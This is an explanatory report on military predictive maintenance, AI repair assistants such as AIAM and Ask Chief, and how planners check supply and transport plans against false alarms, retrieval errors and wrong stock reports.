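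The term "false-alarm rate" can also mislead because it has two meanings. Here it means the share of sound parts that trigger a warning, but some people use it for the share of warnings that are wrong, which is 85 percent in this example. GAO reported in 2022 that one airline claimed more than 95 percent of its predictive maintenance prompts were valid. To match that in the gearbox fleet while catching nine failures, the model could flag no more than about one sound gearbox in 2,000. The airline may be forecasting more common faults or warning only in the clearest cases, and nobody outside it appears to have checked the figure.

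A false-alarm rate also needs a time period. If a monitoring system checks each gearbox after every flight and has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, about 92 percent of healthy gearboxes will trigger at least one false alarm within 50 flights, assuming the errors are independent.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the maintenance officer can choose between three thresholds, with these invented results for the same 1,000 gearboxes:

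| Threshold | Failing gearboxes flagged | Sound gearboxes flagged | Total warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 10 | 198 | 208 |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 50 | 59 |
| High | 6 of 10 | 10 | 16 |

Checking a flagged gearbox takes 5 hours of labour, and each missed failure costs L hours. The total cost in hours is then:

- Low: 208 × 5 = 1,040
- Middle: 59 × 5 + L = 295 + L
- High: 16 × 5 + 4 × L = 80 + 4L

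The high threshold loses the fewest hours if a missed failure takes up less than about 72 hours, and the low one loses the fewest if it takes up more than 745. If the part is critical to flight, a missed failure can kill the crew, so the officer should choose the low threshold and accept about 200 warnings. DoD's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2024), the Pentagon's manual on choosing maintenance tasks, supports that choice because it puts safety first, the ability to complete the mission second and cost third.

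The labour wasted on a false alarm varies greatly, even between parts of the same aircraft. *Summary of U.S. Army Seeded Fault Tests for Helicopter Bearings* (Prinzinger and Rickmeyer, 2016) lists the labour for one Army helicopter model. Removing and refitting a forward hanger bearing, which supports the shaft to the tail rotor, takes just under 2 hours. Reaching the bearing in the main rotor's swashplate, which passes the pilot's commands to the blades, and putting everything back takes about 27 hours, because the blades and rotor head have to come off first. Fifty false alarms would take about 90 hours for the hanger bearing and over 1,300 for the swashplate bearing.

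Both bearings are critical to flight, so raising the threshold would be the wrong way to save those 1,300 hours. A quick first check would be better, such as having mechanics look for grease leaking from the bearing's seals before they take the rotor apart. A second vibration reading from the same sensor would be less useful, because a faulty sensor could produce the same false alarm twice.

If maintainers replace every flagged part without inspecting it, scarce spares are a reason to set a higher threshold. Suppose the depot has 20 spare gearboxes. At the middle threshold, maintainers who replace gearboxes in the order the warnings arrive will use up the spares after replacing only about three of the nine failing gearboxes that were flagged. At the high threshold, only 16 gearboxes are flagged, so they can replace them all, including six that are failing. Ranking the warnings by probability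 would have a similar effect while keeping the lower-probability warnings.

A suspect gearbox is just as dangerous to fly when spares are short. Maintainers can use a low threshold for inspections and a higher one for replacements. An aircraft with a flagged gearbox and no available spare should stay on the ground until an inspection clears the gearbox or someone with the authority to accept the risk does so.

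### How Army aviation grants maintenance credit

Because maintenance credit removes or postpones a check that could catch a missed fault, it requires stronger evidence than a forecast used alongside inspections. The U.S. Army's rules for helicopters are in a handbook called ADS-79, first published in 2009. Cruce and Lewis (2010), in *Aeronautical Design Standard 79-A Handbook for Conditioned Based Maintenance Systems*, describe the process, which for a part with vibration sensors goes roughly like this:

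1. Engineers list the credible ways in which the part can fail, using analysis and field records.
2. They choose condition indicators, which are numbers calculated from sensor readings, and set a limit for each. The detection software should find at least 90 percent of early faults, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5 percent.
3. They take apart at least five of the parts, in most cases, to see whether the indicators match the actual damage.
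4. If so, the Army can lengthen the time between overhauls in steps, up to twice the current limit.
5. Once the system has made at least three true detections of each kind of failure, the part can move towards "on-condition" maintenance, in which its measured condition determines when to remove it.

The new schedule must not increase the aircraft's baseline risk. Maintainers must also have enough time to act on a warning. They download the sensor data at intervals, so a detectable fault must take longer than two intervals to develop into a failure. If the system misses a fault in a critical part, engineers have to find the cause and do more teardowns before any further extension.

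The 90 and 5 percent figures match those in the gearbox example. If the 5 percent refers to sound parts, a system could meet the standard and still raise five or six false alarms for every real fault in a similar fleet. Cruce and Lewis define false alarms only as indications of faults that aren't present. For forecasts of remaining life, they set a limit of 5 percent false positives "at the time of component removal", which could mean that at least 95 percent of removed parts must prove faulty. Under that reading, a model could flag only about one-hundredth as many sound parts, so an office that applies for credit should settle the definition first.

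Three true detections are also limited evidence. By the test-size arithmetic in the previous section, a system that catches only 46 percent of faults would detect three out of three about one time in ten. To show 90 percent detection with 90 percent confidence from hits and misses alone, the system would have to detect 22 out of 22 faults of each kind. Cruce and Lewis justify the smaller sample by the size of the signal. They write that with three samples, the method can reliably detect only differences of at least three standard deviations from the normal average. Their reasoning seems reasonable for a badly damaged bearing that vibrates far more than any healthy one, but it is weaker support for detecting early damage, whose signal may be only slightly above normal.

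Prinzinger and Rickmeyer describe one credit that the Army had granted, which let mechanics skip a check if the helicopter had a working monitoring system. In this check, due every 50 flight hours, mechanics turn the swashplate by hand. The Army also lets helicopters fly when the monitoring system is broken. Mechanics then have to go back to the hand check, and those who haven't done it for years may need practice.

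The 2010 figures may be out of date. The U.S. Army's *ADS-79D-HDBK, Aeronautical Design Standard* (2013) still requires that credits not increase baseline risk, and it also allows them to shorten a part's service life if heavy use or a detected fault justifies it. The Army revised the handbook again in 2016.

### Testing with deliberately damaged bearings

Bearings on Army helicopters seldom fail, so collecting enough natural faults can take years. Engineers speed this up with seeded faults, or deliberate damage. They first run the healthy part to record its normal vibration, then damage it and run it again. Some parts come from the field already damaged. After the test, engineers disassemble the part to confirm what was wrong.

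The program office for the helicopter in Prinzinger and Rickmeyer's study wanted to extend the service life of hanger bearings beyond 2,750 flight hours and swashplate bearings beyond 2,250, in steps of 250 hours. The swashplate limit came from the expected life of the grease. Leaving the grease aside, analysis put the bearing's theoretical life at 15,372 hours. A swashplate failure weakens the pilot's control of the main rotor, and a failed hanger bearing can stop the tail rotor.

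| Test site | What ran | Condition or damage |
|---|---|---|
| Army test helicopter, on the ground | One swashplate assembly and four hanger bearings, for two runs of 75 minutes | Two hanger bearings leaking grease, no confirmed fault in the rest |
| Army Research Laboratory, first stand | Forward hanger bearing assembly, under a lighter load than on the aircraft | Simulated flaking of the metal, salt-water corrosion, sand |
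| Army Research Laboratory, second stand | Up to eight hanger bearings on one shaft, in heat of up to 315°F | Degraded grease, salt-water corrosion, small drilled dents |
| University of South Carolina, tail stand | A tail drive built from aircraft parts, misaligned and out of balance | Hard particles in the grease, salt water, loss of grease |
| University of South Carolina, swashplate stand | At least four swashplate assemblies, under simulated flight loads | Damage meant to cause flaking or overheating |

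The samples were small, and on the helicopter itself only two of the five components had a confirmed fault. The Army wanted 90 percent detection with 90 percent confidence for every kind of failure before the monitoring system could replace scheduled maintenance. Prinzinger and Rickmeyer write that meeting such criteria had so far proved "elusive" for rotating machinery. Both bearings were to stay on their old maintenance schedules until the Army validated the system.

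Results from helicopters in service show that the system still needed much improvement. Between 2009 and 2011, engineers took apart eight hanger bearings that the system had flagged for possible flaking. Seven were sound, and one was worn but usable. An earlier vibration analyser had raised thousands of false alarms on the same helicopter model. Results for swashplate bearings were better. Of the 14 they took apart between 2007 and 2011, three needed immediate maintenance and seven had milder wear. The other four were sound but had not shown increased vibration, so they don't count as false alarms in the same way.

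These field results do not give a rate of missed faults, because engineers took apart only suspect bearings. A damaged bearing with normal readings would have stayed on the helicopter. Tests with seeded faults help measure that rate, since engineers know that every bearing they damaged should draw a warning. But because the engineers choose how many bearings to damage, the share of warnings that are correct on a test stand does not predict the share in a fleet.

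In 1991, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority began tests that deliberately introduced faults into main rotor gearboxes from S61 and Super Puma helicopters, partly to measure how quickly defects grow. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a warning leaves time for two data downloads before the part fails.

### What these tests can show about a learned model

The Army's monitoring system used formulas that engineers could explain. For a hanger bearing, one indicator measured vibration energy between 100 and 1,100 hertz. It gave a yellow alert at 7 g and a red one at 14 g, where g is a unit of acceleration. A machine-learning model may combine many signals in ways that nobody specified.

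Seeded faults can still show that such a model reacts to a particular kind of damage, and how early. But if all the damaged bearings ran on a test stand and all the healthy readings came from helicopters, the model could get a perfect score by detecting the stand's electric motor instead of the damage. Running each bearing healthy and then damaged on the same stand, as the Army did for its baselines, makes this less likely. Testers should also split the data by bearing, as they would split fleet data by aircraft.

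Drilled dents may also produce different vibrations from natural wear. Prinzinger and Rickmeyer acknowledge that seeded tests lack some conditions of real service. For example, the load on the first stand was lighter. A model that detects every dent in the laboratory may therefore miss corrosion that develops over months at sea.

Testing updates is another problem. When an alert limit produced too many false alarms, Army engineers adjusted it and ran the new limit on stored fleet data to confirm that it still caught the known faults. Reusing stored data this way is fairly safe with a few limits per bearing, because there is little to adjust. A learned model can have thousands of adjustable numbers, and after several rounds of retraining it may fit the stored faults closely but do no better on new ones. Testers would need new faults for each major version.

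Some forecasts don't use sensors. PANDA's first method, for example, uses the failure history of a type of component, so testers can't check it with a damaged bearing on a stand. They can instead save its forecasts and later compare them with what happened. If maintainers have replaced the flagged parts, nobody knows whether those parts would have failed, so someone has to take apart all of them, or at least a random sample.

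A correct warning also has to reach the mechanic. After an S-92 helicopter accident in December 2016, British investigators found a previously unknown fault in how the monitoring software displayed data, as AIN's *UK S-92 Accident Investigators Recommend Real-time HUMS* (2018) reported. Maintenance staff had also not always viewed the data as the manufacturer recommended. A detection rate measured on a test stand does not account for either problem, which is another reason to test the tool with its users.

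### Use of forecasts from 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, 20 years after the Pentagon's first policy on predictive maintenance, GAO found that the U.S. services did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. The finding covered any use of condition monitoring or past data to anticipate repairs, with or without AI. Some of the obstacles had little to do with the accuracy of forecasts. For example, units were used to ordering a part after the old one broke, and the services had only begun to let them order earlier.

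Maintainers also doubted the forecasts, sometimes with good reason. The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the right fit for predictive military maintenance?* quotes GAO's account of the Navy's first demonstration aboard a ship. The crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. In a second demonstration on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. Because the Navy made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which one persuaded the crew. Coaching alone would have been a mistake because it would have taught the crew to trust bad advice.

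GAO also described an Army unit in Hawaii that used predictive methods to reschedule work such as oil changes on its trucks, and saved 6,100 hours of labour. The saving was measured, but it is a gain only if the trucks did not break down more often afterwards.

By July 2026 the U.S. Air Force was using forecasting software on at least three older engines: the J85, the F100 and the T56, which powers the C-130 transport. *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts* (McDonald, 2026) quotes John Sneden, the official in charge of buying and supporting engines, as saying that the software draws on all the data from years of engine maintenance. Sneden was describing how the Air Force uses the software, so his statement is not evidence of how often its forecasts are right.

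The Air Force told GAO that it would set measurable goals for predictive maintenance by December 2025 and procedures for monitoring results by June 2026. As of January 2026, it had sent GAO no update on either. The Army expected to develop its own measures in 2027. The Navy is further ahead, with annual reporting and a dashboard since April 2025. Its measures include scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour. Those figures are useful, but they can also improve because the Navy bought better parts or retired its worst aircraft. They don't show how many warnings were false or how many failures came without a warning.

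A unit can track false alarms and missed faults itself. Mechanics would record what they found each time they opened a flagged part, and every time a monitored part failed without a warning. One squadron would see too few failures in a year to learn much about missed faults, so the service would need to combine records from the whole fleet.

### How a repair assistant finds its answer

A mechanic can check a repair answer against the manual in minutes, but checking a failure forecast may mean taking a gearbox apart. A repair assistant is therefore easier to use safely, provided that the mechanic checks its answers.

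Col. Cory Armstead, an officer in the command that built AIAM, told Lawrence that for the early version, which fabricated so much, developers had simply combined a publication with an AI model and asked questions. They needed several redesigns to reach the present version, which pulls text from the manuals.

Ask Chief, another U.S. Army assistant, covers far more manuals than AIAM. Vohra, Roland and Lovato, who work for the Army command that runs it, announced that it would launch in July 2026. It uses OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1 and a library of over 26,000 technical manuals, and it also answers questions about stocks and unit readiness. 商傳媒's *美陸軍導入 AI 輔助維護系統 加速裝備修繕提升妥善率* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary, gives AIAM's planned total as about 7,500 manuals, so the 250 or fewer digitised by October were at most about 3 percent of that total.

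The Army has described both tools only in outline, but systems that retrieve text before they answer commonly work like this:

1. Software converts each manual into text and divides it into short passages, often of a few hundred words. It labels each passage with details such as the manual's number.
2. It turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar subjects get similar lists.
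3. When a mechanic asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
4. It gives the question and those passages to a language model, with instructions to answer only from them.
5. The model writes an answer, ideally with a link to each page it used.

Retrieval reduces fabrication because the model no longer has to produce a torque value from patterns in its training data. But step 3 selects passages by how closely they resemble the question, which is a poor test of whether they apply to the vehicle in the workshop. The model can still ignore or misstate a passage in step 5.

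### Four errors that survive retrieval

The errors below follow from how retrieval works. They are not a record of mistakes by AIAM or Ask Chief.

| Error | How it can happen | Check against the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variant | Two versions of a vehicle have almost identical pages, and the software retrieves the wrong one | Compare the model and serial number on the vehicle's data plate with those the manual covers |
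| Superseded page | The library still contains a page that the Army has since changed | Look up the manual in the current official index and compare its date and change number |
| Omitted warning | The warning is in a different passage from the steps, or the model drops it to shorten the answer | Open the procedure at its beginning and read every warning and preparatory step |
| Misread table | Conversion to text separates a value from its row or column heading | Find the table on the original page, trace the row and column, and read the units and footnotes |

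With 26,000 manuals, Ask Chief is more likely than AIAM to contain the right page, but it also contains more pages that closely resemble it, so it has more chances to return one for the wrong variant. Developers can reduce this problem by making the mechanic select the exact vehicle first, so that the software searches only that vehicle's manuals. A mechanic who selects the wrong vehicle will then get consistently wrong answers, so the data plate is still worth checking.

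Superseded pages are harder to catch because the assistant's link may lead to the same outdated copy. The answer will then match the page, and the mechanic will think the check has succeeded, so the comparison has to use the official index or a paper manual that the unit keeps up to date. A developer can help by removing old pages from the library on the day a change takes effect.

A missing warning is hard to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Suppose a manual tells mechanics on the first page of a chapter to release the pressure in a hydraulic line, and describes how to remove the pump six pages later. A system asked about removing the pump may retrieve only the later page. Each step in its answer would be correct, but a mechanic who followed them without releasing the pressure could be injured. Storing each warning with every procedure it applies to would help developers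 prevent this.

Errors in reading a table can look just as convincing. If a table gives 45 newton-metres for a dry bolt and 34 for an oiled one, an assistant that confuses the columns will give 45 for the oiled bolt. Searching the page for "45" would appear to confirm the answer, so the reader has to check the row and column to find the mistake.

Mechanics can make these checks and still keep much of the time an assistant saves. If a mechanic needs 20 minutes to find a procedure on paper and 10 to read and check it, the job takes 30 minutes. An assistant that finds the procedure in one minute cuts that to 11, including the checks. Skipping the checks would save another 10 minutes but leave the mechanic exposed to all four errors. That might be acceptable when looking up which page describes a radio's controls, but not for work on brakes, weapons or aircraft. The later section on reviewers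 covers who signs off the finished repair and what changes when mechanics patch up damaged vehicles in battle.

Checking an answer against the manual won't reveal a wrong diagnosis. If a soldier blames the thermostat for an overheating engine, the assistant may retrieve the correct page on replacing thermostats even though the real fault is a blocked radiator. AIAM lets soldiers send problems it can't solve to civilian specialists, who reply by video or chat. That help depends on people who may soon be hard to replace. DVIDS's *Army medical maintenance facilities modernize with AI, telemaintenance to support future fight* quotes a manager of such specialists, who warned that some of the most experienced were close to retirement and that training successors takes time. As of February 2026, his colleagues were not yet using AIAM in their daily work.

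The Army will keep training mechanics on paper manuals as a backup, as its rules require, according to 商傳媒. Mechanics need this training to check the AI's repair answers as well as to work during power cuts, because a mechanic who has never learned how a manual is organised will struggle to find the warning at the start of a chapter.

### How accurate the assistants are

Neither Lawrence's report on AIAM nor the announcement of Ask Chief gives an error rate. Vohra and colleagues promise "precise answers" and reliable guidance from Ask Chief, but they were promoting their own command's product and describe no test. An officer approving either tool should treat its accuracy as unknown until the Army provides test results.

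About 4,000 users have given feedback on AIAM. Most asked for it to cover more equipment or for changes to the procedures it offers, which suggests that soldiers want to use it. But users can report only the errors they notice, and they may miss an omitted warning or an outdated page for months.

A useful test would start with questions soldiers have asked, in their own wording. Qualified mechanics would write the correct answers from current manuals before seeing the assistant's. The sample should include enough cases that could trigger each of the four errors, such as vehicles with near-identical variants, recently changed pages, procedures with warnings far from the steps, and values that appear only in tables. Graders should report results separately for each group of cases.

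The test also needs questions that the library can't answer. AIAM still lacked most of its planned manuals in October 2026, so soldiers will ask about equipment it doesn't cover. The assistant should decline to answer those questions and refer the soldier to a specialist. If it offers a procedure for a similar vehicle, graders should mark the answer wrong, even if the procedure matches its source closely.

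Any test result would apply only to the version of Ask Chief tested. Vohra and colleagues expect Ask Chief to improve as it learns from users and as the Army adds data sources, but each change could also introduce errors. The Army could keep a secret set of questions and test Ask Chief on some of them after every update.

### When repair records become training data

The two kinds of tool are starting to merge. Soldiers already use AIAM to record faults for their supervisors to review, and its managers want it to forecast failures as well. The Army is also developing CheckMate, an app that will guide soldiers through vehicle inspections (Grant, 2026, *Army previews apps that put supply chain power into Soldier's hands*). The plan is for soldiers to use AI to diagnose a fault and then order the part from the same device.

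That would save a lot of typing, but it would also let one wrong answer spread. If the assistant wrongly diagnoses a failed thermostat and the soldier accepts it, the app may order a thermostat, and the Army's records will show a thermostat failure that never happened. A forecast trained on those records would predict too many thermostat failures and too few blocked radiators. Testing the forecast against the same records would not expose the error.

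To prevent this, the record should keep the assistant's suggestion separate from what the mechanic found and show whether the repair worked. If the engine overheats again two days after the soldier fits a new thermostat, the first diagnosis was probably wrong, and developers should correct or remove that record before using it to train a forecast.

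## Checking supply and transport plans

A false thermostat failure in the repair records distorts one forecast, but a supply plan combines hundreds of figures on stocks, fuel use, trucks and roads, and an error in any of them can send a convoy to the wrong place or at the wrong hour. A mechanic can check a repair answer against the manual. Planners have no such reference for tomorrow's deliveries, so they have to check whether the plan itself is feasible, how far it is from the best possible plan, and whether it would still work if some of the figures were wrong.

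### How the software builds a plan

Planning tools differ, but many work roughly like this:

1. For each unit, the software takes the reported stock and subtracts the forecast use, hour by hour, to find when the unit will run short. That gives a quantity and a deadline.
2. It divides the quantities into loads that fit the available vehicles.
3. It assigns each load to a vehicle and driver, then chooses the roads, the order of stops and the departure times.
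4. It scores the plan, for example by the truck-hours it takes or the number of late deliveries.
5. It makes a small change, such as moving one stop to another truck, and keeps the change if the score improves.

The last two steps repeat until time runs out. Specialists call this kind of method a heuristic. It usually finds a good plan but can't prove that no better one exists, and it can get stuck when no single change helps but three changes at once would.

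A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about 77 years to test every order in which one truck could visit 20 units. Exact methods are much faster because they rule out whole groups of plans at once, and they can prove that a plan is the best. But with dozens of trucks, several depots and a deadline for each delivery, they may not finish before the convoy has to leave.

### Whether everything fits

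A plan is feasible if every trip in it can be made with the planned load and vehicle at the planned time. To check this, a clerk or a separate program follows each truck through the day, confirming that it is where its next trip starts and that the load is within its weight and volume limits. They also check that the depot will have the stock by loading time, that the driver has rested, and that the delivery will arrive before the deadline.

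Stepping through a plan and adding up the numbers is simple, even though finding a good plan is hard. A second team can therefore write the checking program without using any of the planner's code, and the program can check every plan in seconds. A bug in the planner will then probably be noticed.

The program can check only the limits that someone has entered. A truck with room for eight pallets may reach its weight limit at five if they hold ammunition. If the database records only floor space, the program will accept an overloaded truck. Drivers and movement staff should read the list of limits before the first plan goes out, because they are the most likely to notice a missing one.

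DVIDS's *NPS Marine Corps Grad Delivers AI-Driven Decision Advantage to 2nd MLG* describes a Logistics Capacity Estimator that the 2nd Marine Logistics Group is developing. The tool uses current unit data to show commanders whether a unit can support an operation from its own resources, and why.

### How far the plan is from the best one

Planners rarely know the cost of the best plan, but they can often prove that no plan could cost less than a certain amount. That amount is a lower bound. Suppose a brigade needs 96 truckloads, and the quickest round trip to any unit takes 5 hours, including loading and unloading. Every possible plan then takes at least 96 × 5 = 480 truck-hours. If the software's plan takes 520, the most it can exceed the best plan by is:

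(520 − 480) / 480 = 8.3%

The plan may be closer to the best possible plan than that, and may even be the best, because some units are farther away and perhaps no plan can get down to 480. Some software divides by the plan's own total instead and would report 7.7 percent here, so anyone comparing two tools needs to know how each calculates the figure.

The bound also helps planners decide when to stop searching. Another night of computing could save this brigade at most 40 truck-hours, which is probably not worth delaying a convoy for.

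A large gap is harder to interpret because it can mean either a poor plan or a weak bound. If the planners had assumed that the quickest trip takes 4 hours, the bound would fall to 384 and the gap would rise to about 35 percent, although the plan would be the same. If a plan's total is below the bound, either the plan breaks a limit or the proof is wrong.

A plan within 1 percent of the optimum in truck-hours might still send every truck over the same bridge if the score has no penalty for this. If the commander mainly wants to keep every artillery battery from running out of ammunition, planners should score shortages and calculate the bound for them.

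### Whether the plan survives wrong figures

The third check is a sensitivity test, in which planners rerun the finished plan with lower stocks, heavier firing, a closed road or two broken trucks, and see which units run short. The trucks have to keep their original schedule in these runs. If the software replans for each case, the results show how well it could have planned had it known the conditions in advance, not what would happen to the convoy that actually leaves.

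To find how much of one error a plan can tolerate, planners can increase that error until the plan fails. They can also vary all the inputs at random a thousand times and count how often a unit runs short. This takes more computing but reveals combinations of small errors that do harm together.

The size of the errors used to test a plan should come from records. If past counts show that one stock report in ten was wrong by 40 percent, testing the plan with errors of 10 percent is too lenient.

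Reducing the truck-hours a plan needs often makes it more fragile, because the plan with the fewest truck-hours tends to fill every truck and deliver just before each deadline. A plan that takes 520 truck-hours and leaves an hour to spare at each stop may well be better than one that takes 490 and leaves five minutes. The U.S. Marine Corps has explored building a "digital twin", a computer model of a supply chain on which planners could run what-if scenarios continuously.

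### Ammunition resupply in four steps

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco work through a military case in detail: keeping U.S. Army artillery supplied with ammunition. They propose software that doesn't exist yet, and they would build it as an extension of Maven. Their reasoning is that Maven has made targeting so fast that guns will run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. The process has four steps:

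1. **Forecast the need.** Staff estimate how much ammunition units will use from the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy's situation. Maven already holds the target lists.
2. **Find out what units hold.** Units send logistics status reports, or LOGSTATs, which give their stocks, their consumption and their needs for the next 24 to 72 hours. These are the reports with a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. An Army project called LOG TAK aims to collect them digitally.
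3. **Write the order.** Staff now check the units' figures, ask what each supply point has and write the order by hand. The proposed software would keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send.
4. **Plan the delivery.** Staff match ammunition to trucks, crews and roads, and coordinate with the commanders whose areas the convoy will cross. The software would need a live map of routes and threats, and could then draft a delivery plan in minutes.

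An error in step 2 carries through to steps 3 and 4. Automation removes one check on such errors, since a clerk who writes an order by hand might question an odd number. Digital reporting would prevent typing mistakes and delays, but LOG TAK will also transmit a wrong number faster if a platoon sergeant reports shells without counting them.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope for labor savings in resupply similar to those in targeting, where 20 people with Maven did work that took 2,000 in 2003. They have no measurements for resupply, and the comparison may be too optimistic. They say the U.S. military has made good progress over two decades in sharing intelligence and unit locations, but relatively little in sharing data on ammunition stocks or the availability of trucks and drivers. Scheduling methods should transfer more easily, since the same mathematics is used to assign trucks to deliveries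 and aircraft to targets.

The Army has started to replace some of the underlying systems. Terrill (2026) reports in *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* that a subsidiary of the software company Palantir will combine nine older ammunition systems into one, which will track munitions from production until troops fire or dispose of them. Terrill also cites an Army journal article that found forecasts at lower levels are often based on assumptions and past trends rather than actual demand tied to training cycles. A single system would make these forecasts easier to share but not more accurate.

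### Why stock reports are wrong

Observers at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana followed six consecutive brigade exercises and put the "reporting status" of the brigades' logistics status reports (LOGSTATs) at under 48 percent. Downie, Roosa and colleagues (2016), in *Using LOGSTAT reporting to train as we fight*, don't explain whether that figure measures late, missing or inaccurate reports. They add that most supporting units did not understand what the units they supplied had in stock.

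The problem seems to have persisted. In *The Trouble with LOGSTATs*, Barron (2025) draws on her work as a trainer at Fort Irwin in California and writes that units' struggle to report accurately and on time comes up constantly in reviews of training exercises. Some platoons run out of time to count and just send "No change". Others send reports that never arrive. She found that when leaders order units to do better, the reports come in sooner but stay largely inaccurate, mainly because units don't clearly understand what to report.

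When units count supplies differently, a planning tool that adds up their reports produces a precise total from figures that measure different things. A battalion that has just refuelled has more than 24,000 gallons in its vehicles, so it will appear to have far less fuel than it does if it reports only what is in its tanker trucks. Meal counts also differ if one unit counts meals as consumed when it hands them out and another when soldiers eat them. Downie and colleagues found that units often had only a vague idea of what a "day of supply" was.

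Many units also report in colours, from green for well stocked to black for empty or nearly so. *Assessment-based sustainment reporting* (Belzer, 2018) describes the common experience of hearing that a unit is "red" and later learning that the report was wrong. Barron says units have historically reported amber below 90 percent and red below 70. If red triggers an emergency delivery, trucks may go out to a unit that still has two-thirds of its fuel.

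### A plan that passes two checks and fails

Suppose an artillery battery reports that it has 400 rounds and is firing 60 an hour. The software calculates that the battery will run out after 6 hours 40 minutes and schedules a convoy for hour 5. The trucks have enough room, the drivers have rested and the road is open, so the plan is feasible. The brigade's whole schedule takes 520 truck-hours. No schedule could take fewer than 480, so this one is within 8.3 percent of the best possible.

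But the battery has only 250 rounds, so it runs out after 4 hours 10 minutes and cannot fire for the next 50 minutes. Neither check could have revealed this, because both relied on the reported 400 rounds. Proving that the plan was the best possible would not have helped either, since the proof would also have assumed 400 rounds.

A sensitivity check would catch the problem only if the planners tried a large enough error:

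| Rounds the battery really holds | Difference from the report | Runs out after | Convoy at hour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | None | 6 h 40 min | In time |
| 360 | 10% lower | 6 h | In time |
| 320 | 20% lower | 5 h 20 min | In time |
| 300 | 25% lower | 5 h | Arrives as the last round goes |
| 250 | 37.5% lower | 4 h 10 min | 50 minutes late |

Smaller errors can also combine. The convoy arrives in time if the battery holds 320 rounds, or if it holds 400 but fires 70 an hour. If the battery holds 320 and fires 70 an hour, it runs out after about 4 hours 34 minutes, before the convoy arrives.

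### Catching the error before the convoy leaves

The missing 150 rounds equal two and a half hours of firing, so the report may be a correct count taken two and a half hours before the plan begins. If the software is given the time of the count, it can subtract 60 rounds for each hour since then and arrive at 250.

It can also work out how old a count can be before the plan becomes unsafe. The battery needs 300 rounds to last until hour 5, which leaves a margin of 100 rounds, or 1 hour 40 minutes of firing. A count older than that should trigger a warning.

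A stock figure's age has to be measured from the last count, because a platoon that sends "No change" produces a new message with an old number, and the software may treat it as fresh. Comparing the report with another source helps catch this. If the record of fire missions shows that the battery has fired 150 rounds since its last count, an unchanged stock figure is almost certainly wrong. Barron recommends that battalion staff do this check by hand, comparing each report with their own forecast and calling the company when the two don't match, for instance when its fuel has dropped from 100 to 15 percent without an operation that would explain it.

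Requiring the convoy to arrive before the calculated stock falls below a set reserve gives some protection against an unnoticed error. With a reserve of 100 rounds, the convoy is due by hour 5, so the original plan meets this rule and the battery still runs out of rounds. With a reserve of 150, the convoy is due by 4 hours 10 minutes, which is when the battery actually fires its last round.

The reserve has to cover everything the battery might fire between counts, plus any counting mistakes. If the battery counts every six hours, the reserve is 360 rounds out of 400, and the convoy would have to arrive within 40 minutes. At that rate of fire, counting more often is more practical than holding a larger reserve.

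The most direct check is to call the battery and ask someone to count the rounds. The caller should ask for a new count, because otherwise the person who answers may read out the number from the last report. If the count is 250, the staff can send the convoy 50 minutes earlier, borrow rounds from a neighbouring battery or ask the battery to slow its fire to 50 rounds an hour, which makes 250 rounds last five hours.

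Staff can't call every unit before every plan, so the software could list only the units that may have fired more than their margin since the last count. This battery has a margin of 100 rounds and may have fired 150, so it goes on the list. A short list also helps an officer who has too many plans to approve (see the later section on reviewers).

Barron argues that units should stop favoring punctual reports with bad data over accurate ones that arrive a little later. In her example, each combined arms battalion in a brigade requests 5,000 gallons of fuel it has no room for. The brigade then requests more than 15,000 gallons it doesn't need, which puts four tanker trucks and eight soldiers on the road unnecessarily. A single call to each battalion would have prevented the mistake.

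### Lost communications

An accurate report can become outdated when a radio link breaks. If an artillery battery loses contact right after reporting 400 rounds, the software should keep lowering its estimate and show how uncertain that estimate has become. Leaving the figure at 400 until the next message would mean assuming that the battery's supply hasn't changed.

Units that go silent may also be using supplies faster than the rest. A battery under heavy attack is probably more likely to lose its radios, and it is likely to be firing faster than usual. If planners assume that silent units consume the average of those still in contact, they may underestimate the need where it is greatest.

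Barron says the sender should assume that a report without a confirmation did not arrive and try the next means of communication. Headquarters should set a time after which it starts chasing missing reports.

A unit that loses its connection can also lose access to its logistics software. In Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force*, Jason Rathje of the company webAI says that the cloud services that coordinate AI models don't transfer well to units at the front without a connection. His company sells an alternative, but his point is plausible, and the U.S. Army shares his concern. The Army Applications Laboratory has asked companies for software that predicts supply needs for brigades and smaller units and works when communications are denied.

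Forecasting already has a fallback. Barron recommends that battalions and smaller units calculate expected consumption by hand from published planning factors. This requires no connection or computer if staff have written down the factors for their main supplies in advance. The method lets a battery estimate what it will need, but headquarters can't schedule the delivery until it receives that estimate.

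### False data from an enemy

According to the Marine Corps Association (2025), opponents' doctrine includes plans to paralyse Western logistics, and in the Unified Pacific wargames they strike supply before they strike artillery or manoeuvre units. If an enemy jams radios, stock figures go out of date, and an enemy who gets into the network could also falsify them.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include poisoned data among the risks of decision software, but their examples of data failures involve image classifiers. In a supply tool, poisoned data that showed a false surplus would leave a battery without a delivery, as in the example above. If the data showed a false shortage instead, the tool would divert trucks from units that need them onto a road where the enemy may be waiting.

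Simple limits would stop a crude false report, such as 4,000 rounds from a battery with room for 500, but a careful attacker would choose a believable number like 400. To catch that, planners need a second source that the attacker is less likely to control, such as fire-mission records from another system or a radio call to someone the planners know. Two databases that copy the same stock report count as one source.

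The U.S. Army's article on contested logistics claims that AI systems can detect and respond to cyber threats against logistics command systems. Even if they can, planners would still have to compare the figures, because a genuine report can contain a wrong number without any cyber attack.

### The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool

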